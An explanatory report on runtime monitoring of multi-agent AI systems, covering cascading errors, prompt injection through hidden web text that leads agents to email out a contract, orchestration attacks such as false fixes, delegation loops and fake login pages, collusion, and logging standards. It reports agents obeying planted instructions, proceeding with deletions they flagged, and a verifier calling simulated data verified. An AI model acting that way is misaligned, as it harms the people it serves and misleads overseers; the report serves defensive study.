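# Detecting cascading failures and orchestration attacks in chains of AI agents at runtime

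## Chains of AI agents and what a runtime monitor looks for

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching a task while the agents are still working on it and raising an alarm early enough for a person or a program to step in. It matters most where agents pass work to one another, because each builds on the previous one's output.

In this field, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it; ChatGPT runs on one.) *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing the outcome, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent. Most of the actions are tool calls, which are requests to an outside program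 such as a search engine, a database or an email service. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's text into actual calls and returns the results. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents at runtime, identifies the harness as the natural place to stop a bad action, because every action the model starts passes through it on the way to the host computer. However, a remote service may go on to do things that the harness cannot detect.

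A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or share memory to do one task. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a shared folder. A company can therefore end up with a multi-agent system that nobody designed, as Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) also points out. Systems that are designed often have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits the task, hands out the parts and collects the results. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in such systems, describes this arrangement as natural and popular.

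### One task, three agents

Suppose a company buys packaging film and wants to know each week whether its supplier's price still makes sense. An orchestrator splits the request among three agents. The research agent can open web pages. The analyst agent can query the purchasing database and open files in the contracts folder. The email agent can look up addresses and send messages. An uneventful week looks like this:

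1. The orchestrator gives the agents their tasks.
2. The research agent opens the supplier's price page.
3. The research agent sends the analyst agent the price and a short note.
4. The analyst agent looks up last year's volume in the purchasing database.
5. The analyst agent sends the email agent a recommendation.
6. The email agent finds the purchasing team's address and sends the recommendation there.

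A run is one execution of the task, from the user's request to the final result. Its trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and their results. Someone who reads the trace after the run ends has all six steps, but a monitor that must decide after step 4 has only the first four. The prefix is this part of the run so far.

The topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. In the film task, it is a chain once the orchestrator has handed out the work. The topology would be a star if every agent reported back to the orchestrator, a tree if the analyst agent had its own helpers, and a denser network if all three agents could write to each other freely.

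Chains like this one are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of firms, including insurers, banks and online marketplaces, and found in mid-2026 that few organisations connect agents on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial products start worker agents under an orchestrator. Customer-service systems often had a router that passed a query to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent was active at a time and it received the full original context, which left little room for misunderstanding.

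### A wrong figure that everyone accepts

One week the price page lists film at $2.40 a kilogram, but the research agent reports $24.00. The analyst agent multiplies that by last year's 50,000 kilograms, gets $1.2 million instead of the correct $120,000, and recommends dropping the supplier. The email agent sends the recommendation to purchasing. Nobody attacked the chain, both later agents did their jobs correctly with the number they received, and every tool call was the usual one.

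A cascade is a fault or planted instruction that spreads from one agent to others and grows or persists as it spreads. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with "Cascading Failures" as its eighth entry (ASI08). *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's chair, Sotiropoulos (2026), defines the entry on a slide labelled "Release Candidate" as one fault or hostile event that "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". The trade outlet SC Media reports a similar description from OWASP's list, an initial defect that grows into system-wide impact, and adds symptoms that a monitor could look for, such as rapid spread and spread between separate customers of one service.

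Sotiropoulos gives an example from cyber defence in which a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. The defence agents downstream treat the alert as authoritative and run their automated playbooks, shutting down services and isolating parts of the network.

The OWASP definition of a cascading failure requires both spread and amplification, and covers accidents as well as attacks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, assigns the ASI08 code when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet, whether or not it grows. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a paper on a popular open-source agent, also uses the term for problems that spread through the planning, memory and execution of a single agent, for instance when the agent saves an unverified claim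 and later treats it as trusted.

It is harder to establish how much of this has happened outside the laboratory. In the list's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say the ten risks are not theoretical and name a real case or a published exploit for six of them, but not for cascading failures. Shapira, in *Agents of Chaos*, reports unsafe behaviour passing from one agent to another during a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tested agents that had email accounts and shell access. The exercise was exploratory, so it shows that such spread can occur but not how often.

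Accidents in general are better documented. Kumar and colleagues' registry lists 92 events with no adversary, 87 of which did real harm to someone. Some of these involved robots and other physical machines. Generative systems that acted themselves account for 38 events, 34 of them harmful. These figures cover only disclosed events, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues also declare that their employer sells agent-security products.

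### A planted instruction and a series of ordinary calls

In another week, the supplier's page contains a line of white text on a white background saying that quotations are valid only if the buyer sends a copy of the current contract to a certain address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows. The research agent copies the line into its note as a supplier requirement. The analyst agent opens the contract, which its permissions allow. The email agent sends the contract to the outside address, where a competitor receives it. The email agent's permissions allow this too, because staff use the same agent to write to suppliers.

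The company normally allows each of those steps. Sotiropoulos describes the same pattern in a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". A crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, and the agent then uses its permitted email tool to send out the affected data. Experiments suggest that the initial manipulation can be simple. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, found it surprisingly easy to change the course of a run with light injections in tool results or in agents' replies. In one experiment, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then went ahead with it.

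Security writers have not settled on a name for this kind of attack. *AGATE* uses "compositional attack" for a harmful effect spread across operations that can each be legitimate. Trail of Bits uses "MAS hijacking" (MAS stands for multi-agent system). *AgentGuard* (2025) uses "tool orchestration" more narrowly, for a language model that combines several tools and acts as the orchestrator. OWASP's list puts harmful sequences of permitted tools under its second entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation.

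Here, "orchestration attack" means an attack whose harm comes from how several agents or tool calls combine, though each may look harmless alone. It can involve a single agent with many tools or a chain of agents. A single blatant call, such as a command to wipe a disk, doesn't count. An orchestration attack can also be a cascade. The stolen contract is an example of both, because the planted line travelled through all three agents.

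### Anomaly detection and its neighbours

Many runtime monitors use anomaly detection, which compares each run with a baseline, a statistical description of normal runs. The monitor can learn the baseline from past traces, or an engineer can specify it by writing down how the task should go. As a new run proceeds, the monitor repeatedly scores how far it departs from the baseline. If *s(t)* is the score of the run up to step *t*, and *τ* is the alarm threshold, the monitor raises an alarm at the first step where *s(t)* ≥ *τ*.

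Suppose the film task has run 200 times. The analyst agent opened the contracts folder in four of those runs, and the email agent never wrote to anyone outside the company. A new run in which the analyst agent opens the folder and the email agent writes to an outsider gets a high score, although no rule forbids either action. Sotiropoulos recommends watching for much the same signs: unexpected tool use, new communication partners, and drift, which is a gradual change in behaviour away from the baseline. Drift can be legitimate, for example when the company takes on a second supplier and its runs change as a result.

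An anomaly is a departure from the usual, so a monitor that looks for anomalies can miss harmful runs and flag harmless ones. The run with the wrong price contains the usual six steps in the usual order, so a monitor that scores only tool calls will not flag it. To catch the error, the monitor would also need a baseline for content, such as the range of past prices. A lawyer's one-off request to send the contract to outside counsel is unusual but harmless. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it, will try to make the theft resemble an ordinary week.

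Unlike a runtime monitor, a message filter reads one message or tool result at a time and looks for hidden instructions or forbidden content. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) suggests, for example, using a separate agent to review, clean or flag what the others send each other. Such a filter has a fair chance of catching the white text in the raw web page, but it is less likely to catch the research agent's tidy note that the supplier requires a copy of the contract. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that once an agent uses several tools, a run can be unsafe even if each call is legitimate on its own, because harm can come from how the calls combine across tools and steps. *OMNI-LEAK* similarly warns that guardrails on each agent do not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

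Fixed permission rules define in advance what an agent may do. The simplest is an allowlist of tools for each agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this as a rough remedy when a compromised agent calls tools outside its declared set. The agents in the film task use only their declared tools, so the allowlist blocks nothing. AgentSpec, a rule language covered in the survey of agent communication, allows richer rules that pair a trigger event with a condition to check and an action to take. *AgentGuard* proposes searching for unsafe tool workflows before deployment and turning the findings into constraints. A rule against outside email once the contract is open would have stopped the theft, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Anomaly detection can respond to combinations that nobody listed, but it also raises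 false alarms.

Analysis after the run comes too late for the company's contract, but it can use the whole trace. It usually aims at attribution, which means finding the agent and the step where the failure began. Reid and colleagues note that attribution is mostly record keeping with a single agent, but that with several agents an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain, and that some outcomes have no single faulty step.

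### Counting alarms over 100 runs

Four numbers appear in nearly every test of a detector. The table shows 100 invented runs of the film task, 10 bad and 90 good, sorted by the highest score the monitor gave each run.

| Monitor's score | Bad runs | Good runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 1 | 27 |
| 0.00 to 0.24 | 1 | 54 |
| All runs | 10 | 90 |

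With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor raises 17 alarms, 8 on bad runs and 9 on good ones.

- The detection rate is the share of bad runs that raise an alarm: 8 of 10, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of good runs that raise an alarm: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 of 17, or 47%.

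More than half the alarms are wrong, even though the monitor detects 80% of bad runs and raises false alarms on only 10% of good ones, because good runs outnumber bad ones nine to one. Precision falls further as bad runs get rarer. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false-alarm rate to about 3% and increases precision to 67%, but the detection rate drops to 60%. Plain accuracy is of little use here, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on 90 of every 100 runs.

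AUROC, the fourth number, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, so it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad run above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. We can calculate it from the table by pairing every bad run with every good one, which makes 900 pairs. A pair counts for one point if the bad run is in the higher band and half a point if both are in the same band. Each of the six bad runs in the top band ranks above 87 good runs and ties with 3, which gives 88.5 points. The two in the next band get 84 points each, and the last two get 67.5 and 27. The total is 793.5 points out of 900, an AUROC of 0.88.

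That figure summarizes how well the scores separate bad runs from good ones, but an operator still has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. None of the four numbers measures when an alarm came. A monitor that reacts when the analyst agent opens the contract can have the same detection rate as one that reacts after the email has been sent, but only the first leaves anyone time to stop the contract from leaking.

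## How a fault or an attack spreads from one agent to the next

If each step in a five-step chain is right 90% of the time, all five are right in about 59% of runs (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calculate that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at the 69th step. They treat the formula only as a baseline, because it assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects one.

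Errors within a chain are often correlated. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on the same language model tend to fail on the same inputs. If five agents each fail on 10% of tasks, the chain gets 59% of tasks right when their failures are independent and 90% when they all fail on the same tasks. The same overlap makes extra reviewers less useful. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, one error in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they all miss the same errors.

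An early error can also make later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues put wrong outputs into a model's history, and its later answers became less accurate. They also cite a coding agent running on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The coding figures are weaker evidence because failed edits may be more common on harder tasks.

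Repairing errors during a run counteracts their spread. Wang and colleagues give an invented example in which, at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of clearing the error at each step, about 60% survive.

The harm from an error can grow even if the error itself stays the same. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Each later agent commits more of the company's money based on the same wrong figure. The purchasing agent places rush orders for materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space.

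### A model of how an error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process much as epidemiologists model infections. The model tracks one false claim, such as "film costs $24.00 a kilogram", through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it only quotes the claim to reject it.

The state of agent *i* at round *t*, *sᵢ(t)*, is the probability that the agent has adopted the claim. (It is unrelated to the alarm score *s(t)*.) The average over all agents, *S(t)*, is the expected share of agents that have adopted the claim. Xie and colleagues call it a false consensus when *S(t)* rises above a chosen level and stays there for a set number of rounds.

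Two numbers determine how each agent's state changes. The first, *β*, is the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim persuades the recipient. The second, *δ*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim again, through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. The update rule is:

*sᵢ(t+1)* = (1 − *δ*) × *sᵢ(t)* + (1 − *sᵢ(t)*) × *fᵢ(t)*

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that newly adopt it, where *fᵢ(t)* is the chance that at least one incoming message succeeds. Each sender *j* fails with probability 1 − *β* × *sⱼ(t)*, and *fᵢ(t)* is 1 minus the product of these probabilities. If two agents that both hold the claim write to a third and *β* is 0.5, the third adopts it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

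In the film task, suppose the research agent is certain to hold the wrong price, *β* is 0.9 and *δ* is zero. After one round, the analyst agent holds the wrong price with probability 0.9. After two rounds, the email agent holds it with probability 0.81, and a second exposure has raised the analyst agent's probability to 0.99. *S(t)* rises from 0.33 at the start to 0.63 after one round and 0.93 after two.

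Xie and colleagues also derive the condition under which a small error will grow at first, *βρ(A)* > *δ*. *A* is the table of which agents can send messages to which others. Its spectral radius, *ρ(A)*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue and measures how strongly the connections feed back on themselves. It equals 4 for five agents that all write to each other, and 2 for a star in which a hub exchanges messages with four workers.

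But in a one-way chain, *ρ(A)* is zero because nothing an agent sends ever returns to it. The test therefore predicts no growth in a chain, however persuasive the messages are, although in the film example a wrong price reached almost everyone in two rounds. The test describes growth that sustains itself over many rounds, whereas a short chain can fail after only a few hand-offs. Xie and colleagues call the derived risk score a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor.

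The full model does better than the shortcut. To test it, the researchers planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and tracked it for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. The fitted curves closely followed the observed ones, but this is a lenient test because the model has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match per curve. On traces from the researchers' own attack experiments, the mean squared error was 0.029, a typical error of about 17 percentage points in the share of affected agents. The best-fitting *β* ranged from 0.37 in the fully connected group to 0.92 in the chain, so an engineer cannot measure it in one topology and reuse the value in another.

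### Planting errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as groups in which every agent could read everything. Each system had only a few agents. The experiments provide evidence of three weaknesses, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

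In cascade amplification, one small error grows into a system-wide one. In one experiment, the first agent received a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five frameworks, and an average of 89.2% had in LangChain. Adoption spread one agent at a time in chains, but in star networks it jumped once the hub agent accepted the notice. The reviewer or quality-control agents in some teams did not reliably stop the spread. However, the notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which a model has more reason to trust than an ordinary message, so the experiment probably overstates how far a chance mistake would spread.

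Sensitivity to topology means the damage depends on where the error enters. In CrewAI, an error planted in the hub reached 100% of agents, while one planted in a worker reached 15.9%. In LangGraph, the figures were 100% and 9.7%. In a star topology, a monitor with a limited budget should therefore watch the orchestrator's output most closely.

The third weakness, consensus inertia, is that an error becomes increasingly hard to correct once other work depends on it. The evidence for it is weaker. When the researchers intervened at step 2, the run had accumulated 1.0 polluted rounds on average, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. It is nearly true by definition that a later correction leaves more to clean up, and these figures don't measure how much more often late corrections fail.

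A separate set of experiments used ordinary messages instead of system instructions. Each combination of framework, task type and attack had 60 runs, with one false claim per run. A bare false claim survived to the final result in close to 0% of runs in most settings. The highest rate was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematics problems. When the claim resembled a routine requirement or a security precaution, it corrupted 76.7% to 100% of results in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 31.7% to 51.7%. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a star topology, but LangGraph was among the most vulnerable. The wording of an error and the details of the software can thus matter as much as the topology.

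### Checking messages before delivery

To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that intercepts each message between agents. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed. It marks a claim green if the record supports it, red if the record contradicts it, and yellow otherwise.
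3. The layer deals with the yellow claims according to its setting. "Speed" passes them on with a warning tag, "Balanced" checks those from influential agents such as the orchestrator, and "Strict" checks them all against outside evidence.
4. If any claim is red, the layer returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts it removes the claim.

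The record also stores where each claim came from and which other claims it supports or contradicts, so an investigator can later trace an error to its source.

The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with 1,080 runs for each method. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending. They also adapted two existing defences: AGrail, which checks whole messages for safety, and a control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent may hand over to another. The time and token counts in the table cover only runs that ended with a usable, uncorrupted result. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and users usually pay by the token.)

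| Method | No corrupted result | Usable and uncorrupted result | Seconds per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 92 | 12,749 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 150 | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 218 | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 99 | 19,902 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 65 | 13,323 |

Speed added about 58 seconds to a successful run compared with self-review, and Strict added about 126 seconds. In a separate test, runs with no defence took about 41 seconds. AGrail and the control-flow guard were faster, but mostly avoided corrupted results by preventing any usable result.

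Some results were worse than the averages suggest. On LangGraph, Speed kept only 58.3% of results clean when the false claim looked like a routine requirement. Every run contained a planted claim, so the tests did not measure a false-alarm rate. Strict relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves. A company would need a similar source of facts, which might not yet include recent changes such as a supplier's new price.

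With the layer in place, the condition for growth, *βρ(A)* > *δ*, still held in both systems for which the researchers calculated it. On LangGraph, Speed cut *β* from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 18%. According to the model, the error was still spreading, but too slowly to reach most agents before the run ended. It might reach them in a longer run.

The most useful result for someone building a monitor is that detecting bad claims barely helped unless the layer also acted on them. With its ability to block claims or send them back switched off, only 3.1% of results stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

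### What happened in 95 failed runs

Planted errors are easy to trace, but they may not behave like agents' own errors. Wang and colleagues studied runs that had failed without any planted error. Most came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs on question-answering tasks. One part of that collection contains runs by Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four specialist agents. The other contains runs by teams that a manager called CaptainAgent assembled for each question. A few came from a second collection, MAD, which covers several systems.

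The researchers dropped seven very long traces and processed the rest in batches until their budget ran out. They finished 96 runs and excluded one whose final answer was correct, leaving 95. They balanced the batches by length without regard to content, so the sample is not random but shows no obvious selection by type of failure.

Claude, a language model, labelled the runs. A separate instance read each trace in full and filled in a 38-field form, which included where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether human labellers agreed with Claude on these fields, but they did compare the origins with the decisive mistakes that people had marked in 88 of the runs. The two matched exactly in 40 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude placed the origin earlier than the marked mistake in 37 runs, often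 because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on.

Errors typically began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. A median of five recorded hops, with a range of two to eight, separated the origin from the visible symptom. A hop is a point where the run reuses the error, either within one agent or between two. Commonly, an agent formed a wrong belief and passed it to another agent, which then acted on it. In 20% of the CaptainAgent runs, the trouble began when the orchestrating manager gave the team a garbled or different task.

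In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trace contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but in 60 of those 68 (88%) no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those runs, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The system responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator could detect that it was in a loop, but it would then change its next action and keep the belief that had caused the loop, which returned in another form.

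The zero is hard to interpret because the collections contain only failed runs. A run in which the agents noticed and repaired an error would probably have succeeded and been excluded. The traces do contain some repairs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin later than the human label did, mostly because the agents had corrected the labelled mistake and then failed for another reason. The study therefore shows that detection often has no useful effect in runs that fail, but it doesn't measure how often detection prevents a failure.

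The study also suggests that a monitor might read the evidence the agent neglected. In Claude's assessment, an independent judge that examined this evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, since in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same plan. Both figures are estimates, because nobody reran the tasks with these controls.

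In 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected a request, not because of any agent's reasoning. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these failures. A monitor that records only what agents write would miss such a crash.

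### Families of orchestration attack

Attackers can use the same routes as accidental errors. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) sorts attacks on multi-agent web systems into thirteen patterns. For monitoring, the patterns that depend on several agents or calls fall into three broad families plus a fourth, collusion.

An attacker can change which agent does what next by giving an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work, a false error, requirement or solution. In one of Malla and Siby's scenarios, an agent found a supposed fix for a checkout error during a shopping task, which led to the upload of private session data. In another, two agents passed a task back and forth until the software crashed, and the log then contained a tool call that never received a reply. In a trace, this kind of attack appears as a new subtask soon after an agent reads outside material, a hand-off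 that is rare for that kind of task, or repeated delegation between the same two agents. Legitimate changes of plan can look similar, so the monitor needs a record of what prompted the hand-off.

**Spreading through messages or shared memory.** An instruction from outside can pass from agent to agent, or it can wait in a shared store until another agent reads it. The trace contains the same instruction in several messages, often in different words, so a search for identical wording would miss a paraphrase such as the research agent's note in the film task. With shared memory, an agent may read the entry in a later run whose trace contains nothing suspicious before that point. To connect the two runs, the monitor needs a record of who wrote each entry and who read it.

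**An attacker can split a harmful act into steps that each look harmless.** The contract theft in the film task worked this way, and only the combination of steps reveals it. If the company keeps a separate log for each agent and nobody combines them, each log shows only normal activity. Malla and Siby's delegation loop was similar, since the misleading material was on two websites and no single request looked abnormal.

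**Collusion.** Agents collude when they work together against the interests of the person or organisation they serve. Reid and colleagues (2025) name collusion as one possible result when agents have partly conflicting goals, but they offer no test of it. They also warn that agents that communicate only with each other may develop a shared language that people cannot follow. Possible traces include messages that humans cannot understand, two agents that always approve each other's work, and coordinated actions with no recorded message to explain them. None of these proves collusion, because agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating, and a message may be missing only because the monitor does not record every channel.

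### Whether the agents notice

Malla and Siby tested whether capable agents would recognise an attack and report it. The study included four models, each working both alone and in a team of specialists. They kept the task, tools and browser the same and ran each combination of model, arrangement and setting 12 times. They used the false fix, the delegation loop (which can only happen in a team) and a fake login page that asked for a stored password.

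The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded and, after the slash, the share in which the agents warned the user.

| Model | Fake login page | False fix | Delegation loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% / 0% | 32% / 94% | 0% / 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 0% | 64% / 43% | 69% / 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% / 6% | 61% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% / 1% | 62% / 10% | 50% / 0% |

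A model that detects one attack may miss another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of the false fix and the loop in more than 90% of runs, but it disclosed the password in nearly every run without raising a warning. Malla and Siby tested only four models from two companies and expect the attack success rates to shift as models change.

GPT-5.4 withheld the password in 57% of runs but warned about the page in only 1%. When it noticed that the page's name and address did not match, it usually looked for a password that belonged to the address, found none and stopped. The user would not learn that the page was hostile, and the agent could visit it again in the next run.

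Some apparent resistance was accidental. Malla and Siby examined why the attack failed in 26 runs of the false-fix scenario with teams of GPT agents. In 22 of these, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed. The same mistake would stop legitimate work, so a failed attack is not evidence that the agents detected it.

Models were sometimes more vulnerable in a team than alone. GPT-5.4 gave up the password in 11% of runs alone and 69% in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for the false fix in 6% of runs alone and 58% in a team. Malla and Siby attribute this to the loss of context at each hand-off. For example, the agent that uploaded the session file no longer had the information that the file was sensitive. GPT-5.2, however, fell for the false fix less often in a team (47%) than alone (75%), partly because of the mistaken beliefs about tools.

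Extra safety instructions in the agents' prompts helped some models far more than others. They cut the loop's success rate from 100% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2. A setting that made agents plan in writing before acting did not reliably help. Xie and colleagues found that having agents check their own messages was similarly weak. On every framework tested, fewer than 20% of results stayed clean when the false claim looked like a requirement or a security precaution.

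Even a correct warning can come too late. Malla and Siby counted a warning if it appeared in the final answer, regardless of what had happened earlier. On the false fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user in 94% of runs and the theft succeeded in 32%, so at least a quarter of its runs had both a warning and a theft.

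## Recording what the agents do

A monitor can only detect problems that appear in its log. For the film task, the log needs nine kinds of record, and leaving out each kind would hide a different problem from the monitor.

| Record | What the monitor misses without it |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | A wrong price or planted instruction passing from one agent to the next |
| Tool names | The analyst agent opening the contracts folder |
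| Tool arguments | Whether the email went to the purchasing team or to a stranger |
| Tool results | Whether the web page or the research agent introduced an error |
| Memory reads and writes | An instruction that one run stores and another picks up days later |
| Hand-offs | Two agents delegating the same task back and forth |
| Start and end times | A stalled agent, or one that acted on outdated information |
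| Token counts | An agent stuck in a loop, or a page with far more text than a reader can see |
| Errors | A crash after which other software supplies the answer |

A monitor can detect some errors only by comparing two records. In the week of the wrong price, a monitor with both the tool result and the research agent's message can detect that the prices differ before the analyst agent starts work. If it has only the message, it cannot distinguish the mistake from a real price rise.

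### One identifier through the whole run

Here is an invented trace of the contract theft. Every row has the same run identifier, film-0412, and the second column lists the earlier steps that led to each event.

| Step | Follows from | Time | Agent | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 09:00:00 | Orchestrator | Hand-off | Tasks for all three agents |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00:04 | Research | Open page | $2.40 a kilogram, plus a line in white text |
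| 3 | 2 | 09:00:15 | Research | Message to analyst | Price; "supplier requires a copy of the contract" |
| 4 | 3 | 09:00:21 | Analyst | Query database | 50,000 kilograms last year |
| 5 | 3 | 09:00:24 | Analyst | Open file | Film contract |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 09:00:40 | Analyst | Message to email agent | Recommendation and contract |
| 7 | 6 | 09:00:46 | Email | Send email | Contract to an outside address |

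A monitor can follow the links from step 7 back to step 2 and find that the request for the contract came from a web page.

Now suppose that each agent keeps its own log with its own numbering, and that on the same morning a lawyer asks the system to send a different contract to outside counsel. The research agent's log contains an ordinary page visit, the analyst agent's log contains two opened contracts, and the email agent's log contains two emails to outsiders. File names might connect each email to a contract, but nothing in the logs connects the email to the person or page that prompted it, so the monitor has to flag both emails or neither.

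The system therefore has to pass the run identifier along with the work. *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kube Agentic Networking group within the Kubernetes project (Kubernetes runs programs across many machines), uses two existing web standards for this. W3C Trace Context carries the trace from one service to the next, and W3C Baggage carries identifiers for the agent and for the user who delegated the task. An agent that leaves a file in a shared folder doesn't call another service, so the system has to save the run identifier with the file.

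Each agent also needs a consistent name. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, advises giving every agent a distinct name and having the calling agent record the call, so that the hand-off appears in the trace. If a company registers an agent under one name and the agent's software reports under another, it appears in the log as two agents, each with only part of the history. Quadri (2026) describes KYA, a governance tool from the company Veldt Labs that converts the names to a single form. KYA also temporarily stores which trace belongs to which run, because records of one run can arrive in separate batches.

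The harness should write the log, since an agent that follows a planted instruction could leave things out of its own account. To expose later edits, KYA gives each record a code that depends on a secret key and the previous record, so changing a record breaks the chain of codes. Quadri assumes that a trusted operator holds the key. An operator who abuses it could still rewrite the log.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

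OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can contain other spans. In the coding assistant example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the agent's span contains a span for each call to the language model and for each tool call.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines field names for recording what agents do. The record of a call to an agent must always include the operation and the model provider. It must also include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation identifier and the type of any error, where these exist. Token counts and the name of the model that answered are recommended, and the text of messages is optional.

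By default, the telemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. A default trace of the contract theft would include the call to the email tool but not the address or the attachment. Detecting orchestration attacks requires turning on content capture or adding the few relevant fields.

The conventions are also unfinished, with a status of "Development", so field names can still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, they are now in a new repository. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the move happened in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Wang also lists operations for planning, workflows and memory, and separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

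OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing software built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default, so two agents in one chain may use different field names. Kube Agentic Networking suggests translating other formats before analysis. Coding agents also differ in the kinds of data they export. VS Code Copilot exports traces, OpenAI Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is in beta.

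### Order when agents work in parallel

Time stamps do not always show which of two events came first. Suppose the analyst agent reads the price from shared memory at 09:00:20 by its machine's clock, and the research agent corrects that price at 09:00:21 by another machine's clock. If the clocks can differ by two seconds, the analyst agent may have read either the old price or the new one. To determine which, the system can give each stored value a version number and log the version the agent read.

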